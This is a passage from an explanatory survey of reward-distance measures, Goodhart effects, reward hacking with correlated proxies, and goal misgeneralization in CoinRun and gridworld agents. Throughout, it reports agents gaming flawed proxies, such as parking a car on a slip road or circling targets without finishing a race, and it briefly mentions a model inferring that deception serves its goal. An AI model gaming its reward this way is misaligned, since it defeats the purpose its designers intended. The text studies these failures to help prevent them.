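| Average error in training | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Correlation distance, training frequencies | 0.055 | 0.221 | 0.051 |
| Correlation distance, equal weights | 0.040 | 0.889 | 0.622 |
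| Regret | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the training frequencies as weights, objective C still looks slightly better than A. With equal weights, it looks far worse.

Gleave and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure, in which an agent in a simulated maze had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They wrote a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. When transitions came from an agent moving at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017. A reward fitted directly to labelled examples had a distance of 0.036, so Mirage appeared better. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, against −5.5 for the fitted reward and −5.2 for the true one. When transitions came from an expert that went straight to the goal, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. Its distance was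 large (0.397) only when the transitions mixed random and expert movement.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat their method, but for four rewards learned by standard methods, the ranking by distance stayed the same under all three kinds of coverage. The two with the smallest distances led to returns near those of the true reward, and the two with the largest led to poor returns. This also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place, although four rewards in one simple task are a small sample.

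### DARD

EPIC averages over states drawn independently of each other, so it asks what reward the mouse would get for jumping from one end of the maze to the other. A hand-written reward function may have a sensible answer. A learned one has never met such a transition, and its answer may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) raise this problem in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, and their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses knowledge of how the environment works. It replaces the standard version with

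$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

where S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s, and S″ one that it can reach from s′. The correlation stage stays the same.

DARD avoids most impossible moves, but not all. Its last term uses a move from S′ to S″ that the agent may not be able to make. Skalse and colleagues built a small counterexample in which three states follow one another in a loop whatever the agent does. Two rewards are both zero on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. All policies do equally well under either reward, yet the DARD distance between the two rewards is above zero. They also note that DARD comes without a bound on regret.

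### STARC

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). These also use the environment's dynamics, and they remove one more harmless difference, which is how reward is divided among the possible results of an action. Redistributing that reward while keeping its average changes no policy's expected return. For example, if a move succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for attempting it is worth the same on average as a reward of 2 for succeeding and 0 for failing. An earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, this kind of redistribution and a positive scale factor.

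A STARC distance takes three steps. A function c turns each reward into a standard version without shaping or redistribution. The result is then divided by its size, n, which removes scale. Finally, a distance m compares the two:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

If a standard version is zero everywhere, it stays zero. One convenient choice of c fixes a policy, such as acting at random, and computes its expected future return V from each state. It replaces the reward for action a in state s with the average of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) over the possible next states S′. This average is how much higher the expected return is when the agent takes action a once and then follows the fixed policy than when it follows the fixed policy throughout.

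The main results are two bounds. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under each reward. The upper bound applies to any change from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ rates at least as highly:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

The left side is the return lost under R₁ from the change. The bracket is the range of returns under R₁, so the bound limits the share of that range that can be lost. The lower bound has the same form, with the inequality reversed and another positive constant, L, in place of U. It guarantees that the loss is at least that large for some pair of policies. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

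The worst case covers more than the choice of a best policy. Using objective A to pick among the four outcomes produces no regret, but its distance from the base objective isn't zero. Suppose the choice is between the second outcome for certain and a gamble with an 85% chance of the first outcome and a 15% chance of the fourth. The gamble scores higher under the base objective, by 0.85 to 0.8, but the certain outcome scores higher under objective A, by 0.8 to 0.765.

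EPIC has no lower bound of this kind, and Skalse and colleagues argue that its upper bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity, the size of the numbers in the reward function. Those numbers can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ little in total reward.

They also prove that any two distances with both guarantees agree up to constant factors, and conclude that no one should expect to improve on STARC substantially, though these factors can be large. The theorems establish that U and L exist in each environment but don't give their values, which an engineer would need to turn a distance of 0.1 into a maximum loss.

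Skalse and colleagues tested empirically how well the distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance closest to them in design. A STARC distance with different size and distance functions reached 0.873.

The advantage is moderate, and the distance is harder to measure in larger environments because it has to be estimated from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, when the correct value is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71, when the correct value is 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflates the estimates, since every random error counts as a positive difference. The estimated distances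 still put the five rewards in the expected order.

### What 0, 0.5 and 1 mean

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. It takes the smallest standard version of each reward, scales it to length 1, and halves the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means that the two objectives rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in exactly the opposite order. If one objective is indifferent between all policies, its standard version is zero. Before halving, zero is at distance 1 from any vector of length 1, so the halved distance is 0.5.

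A distance of 0.5 can describe either an objective with no preferences at all or one that agrees moderately well with the base objective, so it should not be read as "half aligned". For two objectives that both have preferences, the distance is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their standard versions. An angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5, while unrelated objectives, at a right angle, are about 0.71 apart. Researchers have also used this angle to explain Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to fail under heavy optimization.

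The robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of matter is an example of the first case. This objective ranks all policies equally in an ordinary room, so its distance from the base objective is 0.5, even though the robot cleans well in training because of a false belief. A distance between objectives does not measure the model's beliefs, which define suboptimality alignment.

### Limits of a single distance

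All of these methods require both objectives to be functions that someone can evaluate. An engineer can query a reward model on any transition, but nobody can yet reliably query a goal inside a trained policy. Estimating alignment without access to the objective is a separate problem.

Because STARC distance depends on the environment, it can miss pseudo-alignment. In the example of the button and the lamp, maximizing presses and maximizing light rank all policies identically in the training environment, so the STARC distance between them is 0. It becomes positive only in an environment where the two objectives rank some policies differently, such as one with a second switch. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this dependence a serious limitation, because one can compute the distance using the dynamics of whichever environment the evaluation concerns. That works when engineers know where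 a model will run. But robust alignment concerns many environments, including some that nobody has described, and a pair of objectives has a separate STARC distance in each.

No distance completely avoids the trade-off between applying to any environment and giving tight guarantees about regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has zero regret, however different the objectives are. A distance that ignores the environment therefore can't give a lower bound on regret in every environment. EPIC can be applied to deployment environments that nobody has modelled, but its guarantees are looser than those STARC gives for a known environment.

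Work on both problems continues. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when the data contain few of the possible transitions, where EPIC's averages are least reliable. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) bases the measure of difference on how the learned reward will be used, such as for planning in an environment that becomes known only later. Some of the measures it considers don't meet the usual mathematical requirements for a distance.

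Even a well-chosen distance is a single number, so it doesn't show where two objectives disagree. With equal weights, objective C, which overvalues the fourth outcome, is 0.62 from the base objective. This is also its normalized STARC distance if all four outcomes are available from a single state. An objective D with values (1, 0, 0.8, 0.2) is also 0.62 from the base objective, but it rates the first outcome correctly and misjudges the other three.

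A model that pursues D picks the first outcome and has no regret, while one that pursues C has a regret of 1. If the first outcome becomes unavailable, the model that pursues D picks the third outcome, worth 0.2, instead of the second, worth 0.8. Telling C and D apart requires knowing which outcomes each misjudges and which of those outcomes the model can reach.

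## How a small wrong component comes to decide behaviour

An objective that overrates some outcome does no harm until that outcome becomes the model's first choice. The hypothetical cleaning robot pursues Ĉ + wD, where Ĉ is its own version of cleanliness and D is the amount of dust in its container. Given the values of Ĉ and D for each of its plans, we can calculate how large w must be before the dust term determines what the robot does.

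### Where the robot's choice flips

Cleanliness ranges from −1 (a floor covered in dust) to 1 (a spotless floor). We ignore the strip along the walls here, so Ĉ equals the base objective. The last two columns give the robot's total score for each plan at two values of w.

| Plan | Cleanliness | Dust in container | Score, w = 0.20 | Score, w = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.95 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
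| Empty the plant pot | −0.95 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

The two plans tie when

$$0.95 + w = -0.95 + 10w, \qquad w = \frac{1.9}{9} \approx 0.21$$

Below this value, the robot cleans exactly as well as a robot with no dust term. Above it, the robot leaves the floor dirty and empties the pot. Going from 0.20 to 0.22 hardly changes the objective, but the regret jumps from 0 to 1.9.

Whether a weight counts as small depends on how much dust the robot can get. If the pot held 100 units instead of 10, the tie would come at a weight of 1.9/99, or about 0.02.

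None of this happens until the robot knows that its hose can lift soil. Before then, its alternative to cleaning is to stand idle, which leaves the floor dirty and the container empty, so it prefers cleaning for every positive w. A robot with a weight of 0.01 and one with a weight of 5 therefore behave identically until both learn that the hose can lift soil, after which the first keeps cleaning and the second stops.

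The jump also depends on how the robot can trade one quantity for the other. Suppose it can spend a share x of the run on the pot. If every minute there lowers cleanliness by the same amount and yields the same amount of soil, the robot still does best by spending either the whole run on the pot or none of it. But if the first minutes away from the floor lower cleanliness only a little, so that cleanliness is 0.95 − 1.9x² while dust is 1 + 9x, the best x is about 2.4w. With w = 0.1, the robot spends about a quarter of the run on the pot, and cleanliness falls only to 0.84. It spends the whole run there once w reaches 0.42. A gradual change in the objective therefore causes a sudden change in behaviour only when the robot has few options or the trade-off between them is constant.

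### Means rewarded as ends

The dust in the container is a by-product of cleaning. A wrong component can also be something the designer wants, but only as a step towards something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that give an agent reward partly for reaching a goal and partly for being well placed to reach it.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. The value V\*(s) of a state s is the total amount by which an optimal policy's rewards, from s onwards, exceed the best possible average. A reward function r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

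$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta V_*(s)$$

where r is the true reward, c is positive and β is above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only change the scale and the zero point. Marklund and colleagues call β the *degree of conflation*.

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to move to the instrumental goal succeeds with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal the reward is −1 per step, and the agent can stay for any number of steps before moving to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state.

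Marklund and colleagues use M = 20 and ε = 1/15 in their diagrams. With these values, a full round lasts 17 steps on average and earns 19, or 1.12 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the worst any policy can do. The following figures come from the paper's formulas, with the value of the common state set to 0.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
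|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Long-run value | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 |
| Mixture with β = 0.13 | 0 | 1.31 | 19.85 |

Under the mixture, staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.31 per step and making full rounds earns 1.24. An agent that maximizes the mixture therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1. With β = 0.12, making full rounds still earns more, 1.24 compared with 1.13. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, staying starts to earn more at a β of only about 0.02.

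The correlation measure from the previous section gives little warning. The mixture at β = 0.13 has a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward when the three states are weighted equally.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any degree of conflation β above 0, the agent ends up with the worst possible policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, which are far stricter conditions than the example needs. They attribute this sensitivity to an environment where the agent can't return often to the states with high reward and can linger in a state that has high value but a reward well below average.

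A bonus for progress can do harm in a conflated reward, because an agent that stays put still receives it at every step. Potential shaping is harmless because, without discounting, it rewards only the difference in potential between one state and the next, so an agent that stays put gains nothing.

Such rewards can arise when engineers learn a reward function from human choices. Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), which cover the same model, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The standard method assumes that people compare two short clips by the reward collected in each, so they should be indifferent between two clips in which the robot never reaches the treasure. Real people would probably prefer the clip in which it gets closer. Marklund and colleagues show that if people judge single steps by where they lead, the standard method learns the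 value function up to a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from practice is an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stops at the top rung and stays there. Another agent, rewarded for hitting targets along a boat race course, learned to circle through the same few targets without finishing the lap. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

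### Stronger optimization and the true reward

The discussion so far assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring plan. A weaker optimizer sometimes picks another plan, which can be an advantage when the objective is flawed. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how the true reward changes as optimization of a proxy gets stronger.

Karwowski and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule as one of two ways to vary the strength of optimization. Under this rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(score/α). The agent chooses almost at random when α is large and almost always takes the highest-scoring option when α is close to 0. They convert α into an *optimization pressure* λ = exp(−α), which runs from 0 to 1.

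Here is the rule applied to the robot with w = 0.22, which can clean the floor, empty the pot or stand idle. The figures are its average true cleanliness.

| How the robot chooses | Knows about the soil | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Boltzmann rule, α = 1 | −0.09 | 0.75 |
| Boltzmann rule, α = 0.1 | −0.36 | 0.95 |
| Always takes the highest score | −0.95 | 0.95 |

For the robot that knows about the soil, cleanliness first rises, because the robot stops standing idle, and then falls, because it learns to tell a good haul from a slightly worse one. Karwowski and colleagues call this pattern *Goodharting* and measure it by the *normalized drop height*. With returns rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, this is

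$$\text{drop} = \max_{\lambda} J_0(\pi_\lambda) - J_0(\pi_1)$$

where J₀ is the true return and π_λ is the policy at pressure λ. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign.) The robot's cleanliness peaks at −0.07, when α is about 0.65, and ends at −0.95, which gives a drop of 0.46 on the rescaled measure.

To estimate how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues ran a large set of experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. In each they drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and took R₀ as the true reward. They then built ten proxies by mixing the two:

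$$R_t = (1-t)R_0 + tR_1$$

The share t has much the same role as the robot's w. Among 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped in 19.3% of experiments. That percentage depends on the environments and settings tested, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. It does indicate that the effect can occur without a contrived example, though most imperfect proxies in these tests did not cause a drop.

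### The geometry of a Goodhart curve

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies is the policy's *occupancy measure*, written η. The expected return is the sum of the frequencies weighted by their rewards, η · R, so every reward function defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomizes.

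A hypothetical room with a sloping ceiling illustrates this in two dimensions. The ceiling is 3 metres high at the left wall and drops half a metre for every metre to the right, until it meets the right wall 4 metres away. The true reward is height, and the proxy is height plus w times the distance from the left wall.

Suppose w = 1 and the policy starts in the bottom left corner. Climbing the proxy as steeply as possible takes it diagonally upward until it meets the ceiling at a height of 2 metres. Sliding right along the ceiling still raises the proxy, since each metre gains 1 in distance and loses only 0.5 in height. The policy ends at the right-hand wall, at a height of 1 metre.

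If w is below 0.5, the slide goes the other way, up to the highest point in the room. As w passes 0.5, the best point for the proxy jumps from one corner to another, just as the robot jumps from the floor to the pot. Karwowski and colleagues found the same jump in an environment with two states and two actions, when the angle between the true reward and the proxy, measured as a STARC distance, passed a critical value.

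In larger problems the path meets many faces. Each time it changes direction, the true reward may begin to fall, and a wider angle between the two rewards makes that more likely. The gain in proxy reward per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, so the last gains in proxy reward are the most likely to reduce the true reward.

That shrinking gain provides a stopping rule. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, the true reward can't fall as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance stays above sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. In the room, sliding along the ceiling is safe if θ is below about 18 degrees. The actual angle is 45 degrees, so the rule stops the policy when it reaches the ceiling. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.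 The guarantee fails if θ is set below the actual angle.

### Why a strictly safe proxy is almost always trivial

A designer might want a proxy that makes such rules unnecessary because no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues called such a proxy unhackable in a 2022 paper on reward gaming. As Karwowski and colleagues summarize the result, no environment or true reward allows a non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable. The exceptions are a proxy equivalent to the true reward and a constant proxy, which is indifferent between all policies.

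In the room example, even if w is only 0.01, a policy in the middle of the room can move a metre to the right and half a centimetre down, which raises the proxy but lowers the height. Whenever two rewards point in different directions, some small move raises one and lowers the other, and agents that can randomize their actions can make any such move.

This is a much stricter standard than good behaviour at the optimum. With w = 0.01, the highest proxy score in the room is still at the highest point. The standard is easier to meet with fewer policies. If the cleaning robot has only its three plans and w is 0.1, it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

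### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that requiring only that the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together isn't enough. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied *optimization power*, which they define as the range of policies the agent can effectively search. Larger networks, longer training, finer control over actions and better observations all widen that range.

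In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as optimization power grew, and in four of those, behaviour also changed abruptly. One proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commuting times. Small networks drove a car from a slip road onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, stranding its passengers but keeping the many cars on the motorway moving fast.

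Pan and colleagues then measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, once early in training and once at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the trained agent but remained clearly positive in most cases, even where the true reward had fallen. Only the speed proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward. Correlation was still related to the problem, which was absent in the most strongly correlated pairs and greatest in the negatively correlated ones.

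Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this observation into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition doesn't restrict the proxy in situations that the base policy never reaches. Human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road indefinitely, so a proxy can be badly wrong about that and still have a high r.

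They also prove a guarantee. Let g be the rise in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under that policy. The rise in true return, in the corresponding units, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is 0 if the two match, and 1/p − 1 if the new policy keeps only a subset that made up a fraction p of the base policy's visits, in the same relative proportions.

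For a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the guarantee is positive as long as χ² stays below 1/(1 − r²). A higher correlation therefore allows more optimization. The limit is about 1.3 for r = 0.5, 5.3 for r = 0.9 and 50 for r = 0.99. In terms of p, the policy may narrow its behaviour to about 43%, 16% or 2% of what the base policy did. If the new policy does something the base policy never did, such as emptying a plant pot, χ² is infinite and no correlation below 1 gives any guarantee.

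Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on this bound. In the traffic simulation, the true reward (in thousands) was −2.28 under the base policy. It fell to −57.38 without the penalty and rose to −1.15 with it. For insulin dosing, the three figures were −72.6, −599.0 and −47.6. These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each case, and choosing it required the true reward, which a real designer would not have.

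### Repairing a proxy or planning for the worst

Two later papers start from the same problem. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r and train the policy against the worst of them. In the same units, the guaranteed rise in true return becomes

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

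This gives a higher floor than the earlier bound whenever both are positive, but both reach zero at the same point, where g² = (1 − r²)χ². The newer method therefore gets more from a given amount of optimization, but doesn't extend the range in which the guarantee holds.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, their method had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still did things the base policy had never done, because the network meant to detect such departures was undertrained. Training the network more reduced the problem, although in two simulations it may still have missed rare events. Liu and colleagues' method also needs a value for r, which nobody knows in advance. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for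 insulin dosing.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the proxy instead. Their method trains a policy on the current proxy, collects human comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. Where the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, the correction tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better run's. This suits proxies that give too much reward for exploiting a loophole. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method needs far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and that correcting a few transitions may be enough.

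That fits the cleaning robot, where a penalty for lifting soil would solve the pot problem. But the method has to let an agent find the pot before it can show that the penalty is needed, so it can repair only the flaws that its own optimization is strong enough to expose.

### A goal that the model pursues weakly

The parallel with pseudo-alignment is limited. In these studies, researchers choose a proxy reward, control how strongly a training algorithm optimizes it, and can compute both the proxy and the true reward. A suboptimality-aligned model, by contrast, pursues its own learned goal weakly, and its search may become stronger after training ends.

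This affects when a drop would appear. An agent trained on a flawed proxy scores higher by exploiting the flaw, so the exploit spreads during training. But training would penalize the cleaning robot for emptying the pot, so its drop is more likely to come in deployment, where nothing may correct it. The same problem is more serious in a model that infers only in deployment that deception would serve its goal.

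The source of the weakness matters too. A Boltzmann agent makes random mistakes, so a robot that knows about the soil but chooses carelessly empties the pot some of the time, and an observer has a chance to notice. A robot that doesn't know about the soil never empties the pot, and in the earlier table its cleanliness only improves as its choices become less random. Testing it at every level of optimization pressure would show no drop, because the robot lacks a fact about its hose that more optimization doesn't supply.

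Pan and colleagues came closer to this case when they varied what an agent could observe. In their pandemic simulation, testing more people gave the agent better information about infections. Its true reward fell slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy. But that agent had the better information from the start of training, whereas a suboptimality-aligned model gets it after its goal has formed.

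Comparing a model's behaviour with that of a trusted model doesn't require access to its goal, so this safeguard could also work for a learned objective. Pan and colleagues tried three simple detectors of this kind on five flawed proxies, and none was reliable. On a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%, each detector scored below 60% on at least one proxy. Such detectors also can't flag a problem until the behaviour has changed.

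We therefore cannot tell how well a model will behave from a weight of 0.22 on dust, a β of 0.13 or a correlation of 0.9 alone. The robot with w = 0.22 has no regret before it learns about the soil and a regret of 1.9 afterwards, although its objective stays the same. Any statement of how aligned a model is should also specify how strongly it optimizes, meaning which plans it can find, how accurately it predicts their results and how consistently it picks the one that scores highest.

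## Objectives that match in some situations and not in others

The robot with the plant pot went wrong when it learned something new. A model can also go wrong when it meets a different kind of situation, even if its objective, knowledge and search strength stay the same. Let region A be the situations in which pursuing the learned objective also serves the base objective, and region B the rest. For a mouse that always runs to the top-left corner, region A contains every maze with the cheese in that corner, and region B contains most other mazes.

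Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the boundary precisely. They call each maze a *level*. For a true goal R and a proxy goal R̃, a level ℓ is *non-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\ell) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\ell)$$

A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal. In all other levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on only one of them. The level is distinguishing because a corner-seeking mouse could take either route, even though it might get the cheese by luck.

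If the mouse loses nothing in region A, its average regret is the share of levels in region B multiplied by the average loss there. In the earlier example, the regret rose from 0.02 to 0.90 only because region B became more common; the loss there stayed at 1. Stating the share and the loss separately is therefore more informative than stating the average, although the loss can also change if deployment includes different region B levels.

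### Three descriptions of the same behaviour

Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in some mazes and runs to the corner in others. There are at least three ways to describe what it has learned.

The mouse may have one objective with a condition in it, such as "reach the cheese if it is near the corner, and otherwise reach the corner". It may instead have two goals, with features of the maze determining which is active. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained agents come to have values, describes agents in this second way. Or the mouse may have one simple wrong objective, "reach the corner", and get the cheese only when it is on the way.

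A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows how a simple wrong objective can go undetected in training. An assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights for her. Alice's true weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant instead learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, as if she liked expensive flights and flying at night. The scores for one training choice are as follows.

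| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, no stops, at night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, at night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, by day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the first flight highest. Alice chose the only non-stop flight each time, so her choices showed little about how she would choose between two non-stop flights. On a later list, the assistant books the flight she would like least.

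An experimenter can test for a simple wrong objective by hiding the intended target. If the mouse's only objective is to reach the corner, it will take the same path whether or not it can see the cheese, so it will cross the cheese's square equally often in both cases.

The other two descriptions are harder to tell apart, because anyone can rewrite two switched goals as one objective:

$$O(x) = c(x)\,O_1(x) + \big(1-c(x)\big)\,O_2(x)$$

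Here c(x) is 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. The descriptions make different predictions only when the agent can change the context. Suppose a mouse seeks cheese in lit mazes and the corner in dark ones. It starts in the dark next to a light switch, 3 steps from the cheese and 20 steps from the corner. Both targets are worth 1, and delay lowers their value. A mouse that ranks whole plans by O turns on the light and takes the cheese. A mouse that pursues only the goal active in its current context walks to the corner, because cheese has no value to it in the dark.

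If an experimenter can edit the network to weaken one goal without affecting the other, the network probably stores them separately. The network could still have a single objective that sums two terms, since it may be possible to edit those terms separately too.

### Success by accident in CoinRun

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level is a good candidate for the third description. To see how firmly it had learned to ignore the coin, they trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. When the coin was placed at random in only 2% of levels, agents missed it far less often in the test levels, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

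Even the agent trained with no random coins missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that could not see it. This may not mean that the agent was even weakly attracted to the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before, apparently because it had been getting the coin when it happened to run into it.

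Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The researchers consider it plausible that the difference comes from the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava. The 59% figure therefore mostly reflects how often the coin lies in the path of an agent running right, and it would be a mistake to read it as a degree of alignment.

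This behaviour fits more than one wrong objective, such as moving right or reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested these two by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" fits better. Their training method also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same training run therefore produced two different proxies, one in the part of the network that chooses actions and one in the part that evaluates states.

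Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent with a deliberately mixed objective. Their algorithm, ACE, used unlabelled test levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. After a person picked the correct candidate, an agent trained on that one alone got the coin in 71.70%. The mixed agent's result was almost exactly halfway between this agent's and the standard agent's. That may be a coincidence, since a small change in the weights of an objective can change behaviour suddenly or not at all. ACE is the proprietary product of a company where some of the researchers work, so outsiders cannot easily check the method.

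### A spectrum of goals in two gridworlds

In CoinRun, the wrong objective is an alternative to the right one. In two of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the possible goals range continuously from the intended one to the worst one that fits training.

*Monster Gridworld* is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

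Shah and colleagues trained agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on runs of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step runs rarely experience a world without them. Their training is consistent with a range of goals, from preferring shields only when there are monsters to always preferring shields. In the test, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps, but they did not ignore apples, so Shah and colleagues place their goal in the middle of that range. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

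Shields never earned a reward in themselves, and the agents did eat some apples in training, so they had the information needed to tell the goals apart, but the difference had too little effect on their score. The published results are averages over eight agents per training length, after Shah and colleagues dropped the best and worst of ten. A middling average could mean that every agent valued shields moderately, or that some had nearly the intended goal and others nearly the worst one. An objective that gives shields a small fixed value, regardless of monsters, would also produce this behaviour.

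*Tree Gridworld* has a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees, and the agent earns 1 for each tree it chops down. The agent never starts afresh, and it keeps learning as it acts. When n trees remain, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\cdot\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

This is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. The agent therefore does best in the long run by keeping plenty of trees standing.

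To see how the agent's behaviour depended on the number of trees, Shah and colleagues paused it at various points in training and calculated its *affinity* for trees:

$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n^{\text{agent}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}$$

Each ρ is the return over 200 steps in a test grid with n trees, where a new tree immediately replaces each felled one. An affinity of 0 means the agent chops no more than a random policy, and 1 means it chops as fast as a greedy one.

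At first the agent acted randomly and the grid stayed full. As it got better at chopping, its affinity became clearly positive even with one to three trees left, and it cleared most of its grids. After a long period with almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recovered. By the end, its affinity was near zero with one to six trees and rose sharply from seven. Its grids then usually held six to nine trees. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent cleared the grid and never recovered.

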